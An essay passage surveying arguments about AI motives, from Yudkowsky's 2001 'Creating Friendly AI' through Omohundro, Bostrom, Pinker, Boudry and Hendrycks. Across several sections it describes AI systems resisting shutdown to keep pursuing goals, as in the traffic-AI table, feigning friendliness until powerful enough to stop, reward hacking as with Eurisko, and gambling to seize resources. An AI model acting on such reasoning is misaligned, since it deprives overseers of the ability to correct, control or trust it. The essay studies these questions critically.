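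In both of these places Yudkowsky was using evolution to explain what human minds can do. His argument about what they want came with the first draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. In September 2000 he had set aside a longer paper on AI to write what he called a small subpaper. By the time Yudkowsky (2001) announced it the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. Its table of contents already had sections on retaliation, selfishness, self-serving beliefs and rebellion. He called the idea of an AI rebellion "just plain silly" in April and an "absurdity" by June. It is unclear whether he had read Tooby and Cosmides much before this, but the glossary of the June version recommends their 1992 chapter as the place to learn about complex adaptations.

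### Complex machinery needs a cause

The fourth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", contains two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is about where motives come from. Yudkowsky complained that people kept asking him what would happen if an AI decided to do something that only a human would want. He would answer that the instinct for doing it was a complex functional adaptation, and that such adaptations "don't materialize in source code" any more than pizzas grow on palm trees.

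In this argument, a human drive such as the urge to hit back has many parts that must work together. They have to recognise an attack, identify the attacker, prepare the body and choose a response of about the right severity, such as answering a punch with a punch instead of a gunshot. Like an eye, the drive is too intricate to have arisen by accident. Natural selection produced it in humans because hitting back was an advantage in the conditions our ancestors lived in. A programmer writing software to manage traffic does not recreate that selection, so the software will not contain the urge unless somebody puts it there or a process resembling the original selection produces it.

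The first inference does not require everyone to have the drive. If only one person in ten felt the urge to hit back, it would still be an intricate mechanism in those people, and it would still not appear by accident in a traffic program. Similarly, most male ruffs lack the Faeder's ability to pass for a female, and nobody expects that ability to appear in software. The inference therefore does not need Tooby and Cosmides's argument about recombination. It takes only one premise from evolutionary biology, that complex functional design needs an explanation.

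That makes the argument fairly robust, but it covers only complicated motives, and a simple one might still get in by mistake. It doesn't apply to an AI whose makers deliberately copy human instincts. It also doesn't cover behaviour that a machine adopts because it is useful, which is what most of Yudkowsky's critics had in mind.

Some of them also objected that the only way to build an AI might be to evolve one, which would give it human instincts. Yudkowsky didn't intend to evolve one, but he thought the objection failed anyway. Evolution produces whatever its selection pressures reward, and the pressures in a computer laboratory are no more like the savannah's than the sea's are. If engineers bred AIs by scoring them on cognitive tests and let their goals mutate freely, the most likely result would be an AI that wanted to solve whatever problem was in front of it. To get a particular human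 drive, they would have to reproduce the conditions that led to it.

### Why people expect human motives anyway

Yudkowsky also thought that humans automatically apply built-in assumptions about how other minds work. Humans were the only intelligent beings around when these assumptions evolved, so nothing in them restricts their use to humans. Someone who meets an AI will therefore expect it to react as a human would, and will find this obvious.

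The psychological unity of humankind means that people share much the same mental machinery, so a man can predict how a stranger will take an insult by asking himself how he would take it. If people had come in several unrelated mental designs, the way male ruffs come in several kinds, this method would have led to serious mistakes, and selection would have favoured people who first checked what sort of mind they were dealing with. Because human minds are much alike, our ancestors had less reason to check.

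Yudkowsky added that people build philosophies on top of these instincts. Someone who believes romantic love is the meaning of life will soon think of reasons why every AI must fall in love. His own view in 1997 fits this pattern fairly well. He felt drawn to what he thought was right, and he assumed that any mind able to understand it would be drawn to it too.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. An AI might resent its makers even though people have bad reasons for expecting it to. The second inference removes a piece of evidence. If people would expect resentment from an AI whether or not it had any, their expectation isn't evidence either way. To conclude that the resentment is probably missing, Yudkowsky also needed the first inference.

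There is plenty of evidence that people readily see minds in machines. Boston Dynamics makes robots that move like people and dogs, and many who watch someone kick one feel sorry for the robot and think worse of the kicker. They don't usually react that way when someone bangs on a keyboard or throws a phone, although there is no more reason to think the robot can suffer than the keyboard or phone can. Some people who live with care robots tell them stories, stroke them and cry in front of them.

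People credit chatbots with minds too. In a survey of 300 US residents published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two thirds saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. Those who used it more often tended to rate the possibility higher.

People's reaction to the kicked robot is quite good evidence for an automatic response, since doglike movement triggers it even in people who know they are looking at a machine. The survey is weaker support for Yudkowsky, because someone who allows a small chance that a chatbot has feelings needn't expect it to want revenge. Respondents had also seen ChatGPT converse in fluent English, which no machine could do in 2001, so they may have been weighing evidence instead of projecting. Neither finding shows that the tendency is inborn, as he supposed, rather than learned from films, toys and cartoons.

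### The AI that gets punched

The longest example in the chapter is about what an AI would do if someone punched it on the nose. When a human is punched, adrenaline flows, the hands form fists and the stance changes, all without conscious thought. People hit back so reliably that we admire those who don't. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI's only automatic reaction would be to shift its attention to the unexpected and unwelcome event.

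The AI's response depends on how much it understands. The punch is the end of a chain of causes. Some unknown motive leads the attacker to want to damage the AI, so she decides to punch it and aims her fist at a particular place, where the AI's nose happens to be. An AI with no experience of people can't work out the earlier causes, and the only one it controls is the position of its nose, so it concludes that it should not stand there next time.

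An AI that knows a little about people realises that moving its nose won't help, because the fist would follow. It infers that the punch was probably deliberate, and that it could prevent another by stopping the fist, getting the attacker to decide not to punch, or removing whatever made her want to. But it may not see what is wrong with punching. Yudkowsky imagined it asking whether the blow was necessary and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. After a programmer explains that this has no benefit, the AI politely asks the attacker to adjust her goal system so that she no longer values the AI being punched.

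Hitting back isn't one of these options. Considered by itself, a return punch only harms a human, and the AI has no reason to want that. Yudkowsky compared hitting back to changing your shirt in response to a fire alarm. To think of hitting back on its own, the AI would have to make several discoveries that people never notice they have made.

An AI would first have to grasp that someone was attacking *it*. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI in training to run a city's traffic. Its goal is to reduce congestion. To do that, it must model the traffic well, which takes at least 512 gigabytes of memory. Someone who hates technology then removes one gigabyte, which is about the closest equivalent to punching the AI on the nose.

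The AI sees at once that the loss of its memory chips interferes with modelling traffic, and so with reducing congestion. It doesn't see that anyone has a grudge against it. For all it knows, the intruder disliked memory chips or wanted more traffic jams. It will find it useful to distinguish between what is inside its mind and what is outside, but this distinction may be no more important to it than the one between memory and disk space. The programmers also interfere with its insides, which it considers good because they are making it better at managing traffic. It has no way to guess that so many human thoughts and feelings revolve around persons rather than parietal lobes or neurons.

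The AI would then need the idea of an enemy. A person who hates someone will obstruct everything that person tries to do, just to frustrate them. An AI might get an inkling of this from chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, but it would take a breakthrough to see that it and the intruder could be opponents in the same way. Humans take this for granted, and Yudkowsky thought it was part of how they think of themselves as selves.

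The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton had shown the strengths of Tit for Tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then does whatever the other player did last. An AI that knew about this strategy might consider hitting back, but it would not yet have a reason to think that doing so was a good idea. It would also need to know that people are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit them in return. The AI must therefore understand that its attackers, and anyone watching, think ahead in this way, because otherwise retaliation would not deter them.

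An AI might get into trouble if it didn't know that people hold machines and humans to different standards. A crowd that sees a machine punch a human will probably want to destroy the machine, no matter who started the fight. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a Friendly AI to have a standing rule against attacking humans, even when attacking looked like a good idea. It could dodge or ask its programmers for help. He pictured the programmers waiting until the crowd had noticed that the AI was too Friendly to retaliate, and then one of them punching the attacker.

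Yudkowsky knew the example was artificial. He expected a real AI to have read a great deal on the Internet before anyone hit it, and he acknowledged in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might copy the human response from literature. The example is still useful because it shows how much mental machinery lies behind a reaction that seems to take no thought.

### Why retaliation would remain a subgoal

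The people Yudkowsky argued with thought that an AI would acquire the human drive to retaliate once it learned that hitting back is sometimes useful. It would notice that an instinct is quicker than a chain of reasoning and rewrite itself to retaliate automatically. It might then retaliate even when the results were terrible. The question people asked him most often was probably a general form of this worry, whether subgoals might override the supergoals they were meant to serve.

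Yudkowsky asked why humans have an instinct for retaliation instead of a theory of it. The instinct evolved long before general intelligence, when no ancestor could have worked out a theory. Genes also can't build up an abstract belief piece by piece, with each piece useful on its own. And humans think slowly, because a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. In the tenth of a second before another punch lands, the brain has time for only about twenty steps in a row. It compensates by doing trillions of things at once, but it needs its responses ready in advance.

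A computer has the opposite strengths to a brain. The one in Yudkowsky's example has 32 processors, each running at two billion ticks a second, ten million times the speed of a neuron. It could perform 200 million steps in a tenth of a second. It might take a long time to invent retaliation, but almost no time to go back over reasoning it had already checked. Most of the work in throwing a punch is controlling the arm, which is necessary with or without an instinct. Yudkowsky guessed that an instinct would make the whole response between 0.01% and 1% faster, or save roughly a millisecond.

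The AI has to weigh this benefit against the occasions when the instinct would trigger retaliation and reasoning would not, such as when somebody bumps into it by accident. If the instinct saves a millisecond each time and misfires once in a thousand times, it is worth having only if a misfire sets the AI back by less than a second. Hitting an innocent person would set it back much more, whether it cares about people or only about traffic. The AI judges the change by its current goals, and the change would do those goals more harm than good. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI would almost certainly leave retaliation as a subgoal.

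I think this is a good reply to the objection as people put it to him.

This argument depends on the AI making the decision itself and weighing the consequences properly. A slower machine might need ready-made responses for the same reason humans do. A process that rewarded an AI directly for hitting back could also give it a reflex to do so regardless of its goals, which is roughly how humans got that reflex.

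Even if the reply is right, the AI might still hit people, and an AI that does so whenever it serves its goals can be just as dangerous as one with a temper. Yudkowsky claimed that such behaviour would depend on the AI's supergoals, so a designer who got those right would not also have to fight a separate urge to hit people. He believed that a Friendly AI could go through its entire existence without retaliating against a single human.

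### Four candidates for chief

Yudkowsky next applied the same reasoning to selfishness, and then to the way people deceive themselves in their own favour. He imagined four equally competent people who wanted to lead a hunter-gatherer tribe twenty thousand years ago.

| What the candidate wants | What the candidate says | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The perks | That he wants the perks | Nobody has a reason to support him |
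| The good of the tribe | That she will do as well as anyone else | She has nothing special to promise |
| The good of the tribe | That he will do far better than the others, which he wrongly believes | None that the tribe can see |
| The perks | That she will do far better than the others, which she doesn't believe | She is lying, and people are good at spotting lies |

The third candidate wins because he is honestly mistaken about his own abilities and so can make splendid promises sincerely. If the tendency to make such mistakes is heritable, it will spread, and over many generations people will come to seek power while honestly believing they want it for everyone else's benefit.

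This explanation is plausible but speculative, and it depends on people being able to detect lies. In experiments, people detect strangers' lies only slightly better than chance. But members of a small tribe would have known one another all their lives, which should have made lying harder. Even a modest risk of getting caught would give the sincere candidate some advantage.

The evolutionary explanation for self-serving beliefs requires rivals who can also cooperate and who can gain by lying. It also requires something like a face, which reveals what its owner believes and is hard to control. Yudkowsky thought that nobody would reproduce all of these conditions by accident while developing an AI, and that doing so on purpose would be extraordinarily reckless. Without them, he wrote, an AI was as likely to start bending its beliefs in favour of some tadpole in a puddle as in its own favour.

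He immediately admitted that this was not strictly true. A fault in an AI's goal system is more likely to make the AI value something inside itself than something unrelated, such as a tadpole. For example, it might start to value the internal signal that marks success instead of the success itself. That would be a malfunction rather than a bias that serves a function, but it is still an exception to the claim that a machine has no tendency to favour anything about itself.

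### Rebellion

If human drives need human causes, the standard film plot in which an AI rebels makes little sense. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might do things people would regard as hostile, but he objected to the word "rebellion" because it suggests a hidden, burning resentment. Our ancestors spent millions of years in groups where politics largely determined who got the food and the best mates. They evolved emotions for noticing exploitation, resenting low status, and overthrowing the chief in order to take the chief's place. A machine has no such history, so it would not feel humiliated by being useful to others all day.

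He collected other similar clichés. In films, an AI that turns evil instantly acquires all the negative human emotions, and an AI that has shown no reaction to thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator. He guaranteed that a real AI, even one trying to exterminate humanity, would not make speeches about how humans had had their time and were now as obsolete as the dinosaurs.

The guarantee was too strong. By Yudkowsky's own account of subgoals, an AI would make such a speech if it expected the speech to help, perhaps by demoralising its opponents. His argument does make it unlikely that an AI would need to justify itself, as the people in the tribe did, whether or not anyone was listening.

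### Djinns and golems

Yudkowsky stressed that the chapter did not mean there was nothing to worry about, but he thought films had trained people to worry about exactly the wrong things. People imagined piling up safeguards against a treacherous servant. Most of those safeguards would take effect only after the AI had stopped wanting to be Friendly, when he thought it would already be too late.

Yudkowsky used old stories about wishes to separate a realistic danger from an unrealistic one. A wish can be interpreted in many ways, some of which fit the words but not the person's intention. In what he called the diabolic version, the one granting the wish understands the intention and maliciously avoids it. A man who asks for his youth back becomes a baby, and one who asks for a long life becomes a Galápagos tortoise. The golemic version involves no malice. A golem is a clay creature that follows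 its maker's instructions. In examples Yudkowsky took from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, golems dig ditches ten miles long or polish dishes until they are as thin as paper, because they don't understand when to stop.

The first inference counts heavily against the djinn, who resents taking orders and has wishes that nobody gave him. If anything, it makes the golem more likely, because the ability to tell what someone means is also complicated machinery. That ability, along with common sense and kindness, will be missing from source code unless something puts it there, just as spite will.

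Yudkowsky thought people worried too much that an AI would misread their wishes. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about mistaking this for a decision to pave it, or to spend the rest of their life crossing it. Minds can evidently act on the intention behind a goal when the goal is their own, so he wanted to build an AI that would share its makers' intentions instead of obeying their words. But people can do this because they already have the mental machinery for it, and he was proposing to build that machinery from scratch.

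In a footnote about the traffic controller, he gave an example of what could happen without it. A Friendly AI would try to reduce congestion because people want to get to places on time. An AI that simply regarded congestion as bad might start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad," rather than a fanatic who thought that traffic mattered more than human life.

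## Selfishness as an evolved trait and the safety of machines without it, 2001 onwards

A machine without temper or resentment might still be selfish. Yudkowsky found the expectation that machines would be selfish one of the hardest for people to give up. He called the lack of selfishness the "foundation stone" of Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean having an observer-centred goal system, one built around the welfare of the mind that has it. This covers more than letting twenty strangers die to save one's own life. Human goals are much the same from person to person, except that each person's goals centre on that person: *I* want to eat, *my* children should be safe, people should respect *me*. We would expect natural selection to produce such goals, since it favours wants that help their owner and the owner's relatives.

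An engineered AI has no such history. Yudkowsky pictured someone pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what was behind it. Asked about its own welfare, a young Friendly AI would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but be no more persuaded by it.

Yudkowsky accepted that any sophisticated mind needs a model of itself, but he did not think it would therefore start to care about itself. An AI would have to keep track of its own code and memory, and many of its subgoals would involve improving them. But people do much of their work on computers without feeling any need to value them for their own sake. He also argued that a mind that became selfish through thinking about itself ought to end up valuing its goal system, the part that does the valuing. Humans instead value the whole human, which is the unit that reproduces,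 as one would expect if selfishness came from selection.

I think that is a clever argument about where human selfishness came from, though it can't show that selfishness has no other route. If it is right, selfishness has to be added to a mind, so a Friendly AI would have no selfish impulses to overcome. This mattered to Yudkowsky because he thought it hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved once it could rewrite its own code. Concern for people also has to be added.

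### Pain, pleasure and the success counter

Many people told Yudkowsky that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because nothing else would be rational. He replied by asking what pain and pleasure do.

Pain in its simplest form is negative feedback that makes an animal less likely to repeat whatever led to the injury. In humans it also signals damage and forces us to pay attention, sometimes long after we can do anything useful about it. Severe pain can even drive people insane. Yudkowsky suggested that ancestors hurt that badly usually died soon anyway, so their state of mind made little difference to how many children they left.

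A machine that can reason could learn from mistakes and protect its injuries without pain. Suppose an AI is crossing a room, gets distracted and slips on a banana peel. It can work out that the distraction caused the fall and the fall delayed it, then give less weight to the parts of its mind that distracted it and more to those that had been prompting it to look at the floor. If it has broken a toe, it can work out that walking on the toe would worsen the damage and hinder it in crossing other rooms, so it keeps its weight off the toe and arranges a repair. Pain, like retaliation, had to work more automatically because it evolved long before reasoning.

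A subtler version of the objection applies to any system that tracks its own performance. A chess program that counts the games it wins might stop playing and increase the counter instead. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that had wires in the pleasure centres of their brains and pressed a lever for stimulation instead of eating.

Yudkowsky answered that if an AI were bound to confuse the counter with success, it should also confuse its belief about the counter with the counter, and there would be no obvious place to stop. More importantly, an AI judges possible futures by its current goals. If a traffic AI imagines itself with an enormous counter and a gridlocked city, its reaction will be "Uh oh", because it wants the cars to move.

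But this works only if the AI's goal really is about cars. Eurisko, Lenat's program from the early 1980s, had already shown what can happen otherwise. One of its rules quickly earned nearly the highest score possible, and the researchers were excited until they found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put some of the code where the rules couldn't alter it.

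Yudkowsky thought a more mature AI would recognise such a trick as a malfunction. It would if it cared about discoveries, but an AI that cared about the score would see the trick as a good way to raise it. Engineers still have this problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes "reward hacking", in which a system trained by rewards finds a loophole that earns the reward without doing what its designers intended. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the claim that every mind must pursue its own pleasure or some equivalent, but it doesn't show that a particular machine won't do so.

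### Trade, friendship and bacteria

Others argued that because capitalist economies outperform communist ones, a society of selfish AIs might outperform a society of Friendly ones. Yudkowsky thought this got the lesson of capitalism backwards. Human economies have to work through self-interest because humans are self-interested. Friendly AIs could give the most resources to the best thinkers, or trade with one another, whenever that produced the best results. They could also use arrangements that left some AIs worse off, which selfish AIs would have to reject.

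Another proposal was to treat AIs well so that they would treat us well in return. Yudkowsky agreed that getting along with anyone who can help or hurt you is a sensible subgoal for almost any mind, including one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. But this subgoal makes sense only while the two sides are roughly equal in power. Human friends often stand by each other even when they no longer benefit, and he thought evolution had given us an instinct for that. Somebody would have to build that instinct into an AI, which would be no easier than building an AI that was unconditionally Friendly.

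He gave an example of how badly a bargain could go. In 2001 there were about six billion people, so an AI accepted as an equal citizen might expect a six-billionth of the solar system. A human would usually prefer a comfortable share to a tiny chance of owning everything, because a second planet adds little to one's life. But an AI might value resources in strict proportion to their quantity. If it had a 1% chance of seizing the whole solar system, and stood to lose only its citizen's share, the gamble would look 60 million times better than the bargain.

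Deliberately giving an AI a selfish instinct would not make it selfish in the human way, because many other instincts limit our selfishness, including some that kept our ancestors from becoming a threat to their own group. An AI whose only supergoal was its own welfare would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. Yudkowsky added that making a selfless AI selfish later is much easier than making a selfish AI selfless, so builders who were unsure should start with a selfless one.

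### The chess robot that won't be switched off

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk in Memphis about how a chess-playing robot could become dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. The definition applied whatever the goal was and however engineers had built the system.

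Omohundro said that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would know that it couldn't play chess once it was off. It would also protect its goal, since a future version of itself that preferred draughts would play less chess. It would want more space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them, and it would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in getting them.

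None of this requires the robot to value itself. Omohundro (2016) reduced the part about self-protection to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily explained it to his friends. At some of Omohundro's lectures, however, adults had stood up, red in the face, to shout objections.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He began much as Yudkowsky had, by warning against attributing human motives to machines. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it too would have evolved, but an AI needn't care about any of them for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations,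 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though most do so.

The traffic AI example helps show when the argument applies. If the AI's only goal is to prevent delays, and it prevents a million hours of them a year, how much switching it off would set back that goal depends on what happens afterwards.

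| After the AI is switched off | Hours of delay prevented each year | What the AI has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces it | 0 | Resist, to save 1,000,000 hours |
| Human controllers take over | 400,000 | Resist, to save 600,000 hours |
| An identical AI takes over | 1,000,000 | Nothing |
| A better AI with the same goal takes over | 1,200,000 | Help, to save 200,000 hours |

The AI's own survival has no value in any row. A selfish AI would resist in all four cases, but this one would willingly let a better successor replace it. (The table leaves out the downsides of resisting, such as the risk that the city bans AI traffic control after a failed attempt.) Bostrom similarly thought that a software agent would care more about preserving its goals than about preserving any particular copy of itself. Humans tend to feel the opposite because most of us value survival for its own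 sake.

### How much Yudkowsky had already granted

The traffic AI of 2001 already had a subgoal of keeping its memory. If losing one memory chip is bad for traffic, losing all of them is worse, so the AI's reason for objecting to the theft of a chip is also a reason to object to being switched off.

Yudkowsky drew this conclusion himself in a section on "convergent subgoals". He wrote that a typical goal system would aim for a future containing a capable mind with the same goals. The system's own survival is a simple way to achieve this, but a mind with the same goals that had just arrived from a distant star would do equally well. He also noted exceptions. An AI whose goal was to do something once, in a way that no later event could undo, would have no reason to continue existing afterwards, and an AI whose goal was to end its own existence would not try to survive.

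Yudkowsky's list of convergent subgoals to avoid included breaking up human bodies to use the matter in computers. Using the whole solar system this way might help an AI only very slightly, but the AI would have no reason to forgo even a slight benefit unless its goals favoured leaving things as they were. He therefore never believed that being unselfish was enough to make a machine safe, and his work already contained much of what people later cited Omohundro and Bostrom for. They made the argument their focus, whereas Yudkowsky had said that convergent subgoals were not a "killer problem" for Friendly AI.

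Yudkowsky argued that a subgoal cannot override the supergoal it serves, so a Friendly AI that could survive only by killing people would not want to survive. This is correct if the builders have got the supergoal right. If they haven't, the AI may have good reasons to hide the fact. Yudkowsky expected that if Friendliness failed in an AI of roughly human ability, the AI would keep acting Friendly until it was powerful enough to stop. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be poor evidence of its goals.

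In his talk, Omohundro also made a point, which he credited to Carl Shulman, that poses a problem for Yudkowsky's account of retaliation. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would keep retaliation as a subgoal, because turning it into an instinct would save about a millisecond and lead to harmful mistakes. But a threat to retaliate is not very convincing if everyone knows you will reconsider when the time comes. An AI could solve this problem by giving itself a genuine desire to punish anyone who harmed it, even when doing so harmed itself, and letting others see that it had this desire. Some economists explain human vengefulness in a similar way.

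This works only if others can inspect the AI's goals and believe what they find. Still, Yudkowsky's comparison left out deterrence, which could outweigh both the millisecond and the mistakes. His claim that complex motives need a cause still holds, because here the AI itself is the cause. But the fact that nobody gave a machine a motive is less reassuring if the machine can give itself one.

### Primate dramas

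In 2015 the website Edge asked 192 contributors what they thought about machines that think. Tooby, whose work Yudkowsky had drawn on, answered in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto AIs because humans evolved to deal with rivals of their own kind. Yudkowsky had written something very similar in 2001, but Tooby drew a different conclusion about where the danger lay.

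Tooby described animals like us as motivated intelligences capable of taking action. AIs in 2015 had trivial motives at most, no comprehensive picture of the world to connect them to, and few things they could do, such as running refineries and turning furnaces on and off. He compared them to Buddhas, contemplating without desire, and said that giving AIs strong desires and the power to act on them "would be insane". The danger he could foresee came from humans whose evolved programs for dominance had been triggered and who were acquiring ever better weapons, including computational ones.

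The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker was also reassuring. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complained that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on the testosterone-sensitive circuits of one species of primate. Intelligence, he argued, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it does not determine the goal. He found it telling that so few prophets of doom imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate innocent people.

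The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel agreed that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or, more accurately, to reproduce. He wrote in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015) that computers don't mind being switched off.

These answers share a premise that Yudkowsky and Bostrom also accepted. Pinker's claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence is more or less what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Pinker concluded that an intelligent machine needn't want to conquer anyone, while Bostrom concluded that it needn't want anything we would recognise as good and might get in our way while pursuing something else.

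### Harm without hostility

The standard reply to Pinker is that an AI can kill people without anything like an alpha male's desire to dominate them. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence cares only about calculating more decimal places of pi. People are made of matter it could use, and they might interfere. It may cooperate with them while that helps the calculation, but it will destroy humanity if it ever expects to get more decimals that way.

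Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, made this complaint in comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. One of them, a great admirer of Pinker's books, was sad to see him argue about the subject for years without apparently knowing about instrumental convergence. That isn't quite fair to his 2015 essay, in which he considered an AI so good at pursuing one goal, such as commandeering energy, that it overrode others, such as human safety. He thought engineers would prevent this with the same common sense they use when designing table saws and food processors. He also thought AI was progressing slowly enough to leave plenty of time to learn from small mistakes.

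The comparison with table saws is weak, because a saw doesn't look for a way round its guard. Omohundro had argued that a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. Pinker's forecast of slow progress has also turned out badly. He wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". Eleven years later, Heylighen, who is also sceptical about catastrophe, describes language models whose answers are virtually indistinguishable from those of a very knowledgeable human.

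Tooby's reassurance is dated for a similar reason. He was describing machines that could do very little, and companies now offer AI agents that can read people's email and act on it. These agents may not be "seething with desire", as he put it, but they can do more than switch a furnace on and off. His worry about humans still applies, because a person who wants to dominate others can use an unselfish machine as easily as a selfish one.

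### Objections to the chess robot

The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers Omohundro and Bostrom more directly in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. He argues that a chess program wants to win only in a loose sense. Its goal is confined to a single game, or even a single move, and no program has ever resisted being switched off just before it could deliver checkmate. Selection gave humans persistent goals that apply in every situation, and he thinks people who expect a machine to have such goals are projecting.

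But an ordinary chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, including the switch. Omohundro was talking about systems powerful enough to have that information. Boudry's example does show that a machine can be very good at a task without having any goals beyond it. He recommends making the goals of future AIs conditional in the same way, so that they pursue an objective only while they are running and always subject to further instructions.

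This is less of a disagreement than it looks. Omohundro had defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and Boudry is proposing a way to counteract them. The details are difficult, though. He suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. If the AI expects to earn nothing once it is off, a reward of zero is no worse than obeying, and any chance of resisting without detection would make resistance the better bet. (Some current models have tried to avoid replacement in staged tests, which Boudry puts down to role-play.)

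Heylighen traces values back further than selfishness, to a living thing's need to keep rebuilding itself or die. Selection has given living things internal signals that stand in for death, so an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before the poison can kill it. Language models make things for other people and take their goals from the user's prompt, so Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Yudkowsky could have agreed with most of this in 2001.

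Heylighen also thinks he can rule out instrumental convergence. He takes the argument for it to need a complete utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and he argues that no machine could have one, because real situations involve too many interacting variables for any computer to work out the value of every possible outcome. I doubt that the argument needs one. Deep Blue protected its queen even though it couldn't follow every line of play to the end. A machine has to understand very little about the world to recognize that it won't finish a job if someone switches it off. Taking goals from prompts doesn't avoid the problem, because a prompt can set a long task, and until the task is done the machine has the same reason to keep running as the traffic AI.

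### Breeding an AI

So far the machines have had no history of selection, but engineers could give them one by breeding AIs, which some of Yudkowsky's critics thought would be necessary.

Yudkowsky doubted that breeding would be an efficient method. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power for improving itself, and testing each change takes 10. It could use 990 units to think of one very good change, use 90 units on each of ten reasonable ones, or test a hundred changes made blindly. Evolution is limited to the last option because it involves no thought, but Yudkowsky expected that an intelligent system would rarely choose it.

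He used a chess tournament to show why breeding needn't bring selfishness back. In his example, engineers make many copies of an AI, alter them at random and keep whichever ones win at chess. Their descendants would evolve an instinct for protecting pawns but not for protecting their own memory, because only losing ever threatens it. They wouldn't evolve a wish to reproduce either. If the first AI played chess only because winning allowed it to have copies, later generations would tend to lose that reason and keep the desire to win, because the simpler motive works just as well.

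The same process would strip out Friendliness and anything else the test didn't reward. The result might be an AI that wanted only to win at chess, the kind Omohundro later warned about. Yudkowsky concluded that even carefully directed evolution was less safe than letting an AI improve its own design, and that blind evolution was not safe at all. He worried that somebody would try it anyway, because evolutionary methods were fashionable in academia and might attract far more money and hardware than other approaches.

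If someone did, he thought the best protection would be to start with AIs that were already Friendly and could read their own code. They would compete only because they expected the contest to produce better Friendly AIs, and they could check each mutation and reject the harmful ones. He pointed out that humans evolved without anyone watching for mistakes. He considered it almost absurd that a community of such AIs would gradually drift into selfishness. That may be reasonable if the first generation is as he describes, but nobody has shown how to build one like that.

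### Competition or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that ordinary competition could subject AI systems to natural selection. The conditions are enough for it to occur, since AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and the successful ones spread.

Hendrycks argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the special circumstances in which it produces altruism are mostly absent from AI development. He also argued that competition may weaken human safety measures so much that natural selection becomes the main influence on which AIs survive. The two problems reinforce each other, since selfish AIs would be more likely to take control from humans, who would then be less able to select against selfishness. He allowed that unprecedented global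 coordination could prevent this.

"Selfish" means something different here from what it meant in 2001. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, counts a trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that automates a job and puts people out of work behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. So does an AI that helps develop more intelligent AIs that are harder for people to understand. Neither needs an observer-centred goal system to be selfish in this sense. Hendrycks could therefore be entirely right about which AIs will spread even if Yudkowsky is right that none of them care about themselves.

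Selection of this kind could be fast. The milk allele in the earlier example took about 236 generations to become nearly universal. Companies can replace software much faster than a population can replace its genes, so the advantages can be far larger. A variant that doubled relative to its rivals each round would spread as far in 17 rounds.

In 2025 Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied that the evolution of AI looks much more like the domestication of animals. A farmer chooses which animals breed, instead of leaving it to whichever survive in the wild. AI developers similarly choose which systems to build on, and they pick cooperative and obedient ones. Boudry mentions that ChatGPT and similar models are friendly to the point of obsequiousness. The comparison may even understate his case, because wolves were already selfish when people began to tame them, whereas an AI needn't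 start out that way.

People are doing the selecting, as Boudry says, but breeders can select only for what they notice. A farmer can tell whether a bull is placid, whereas a company that rewards polite answers will get them from an AI that is hiding something as well as from one that isn't. Companies also compete for customers, so they select what sells. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes this as "survival of the most addictive", and an obsequious chatbot is a fairly good example.

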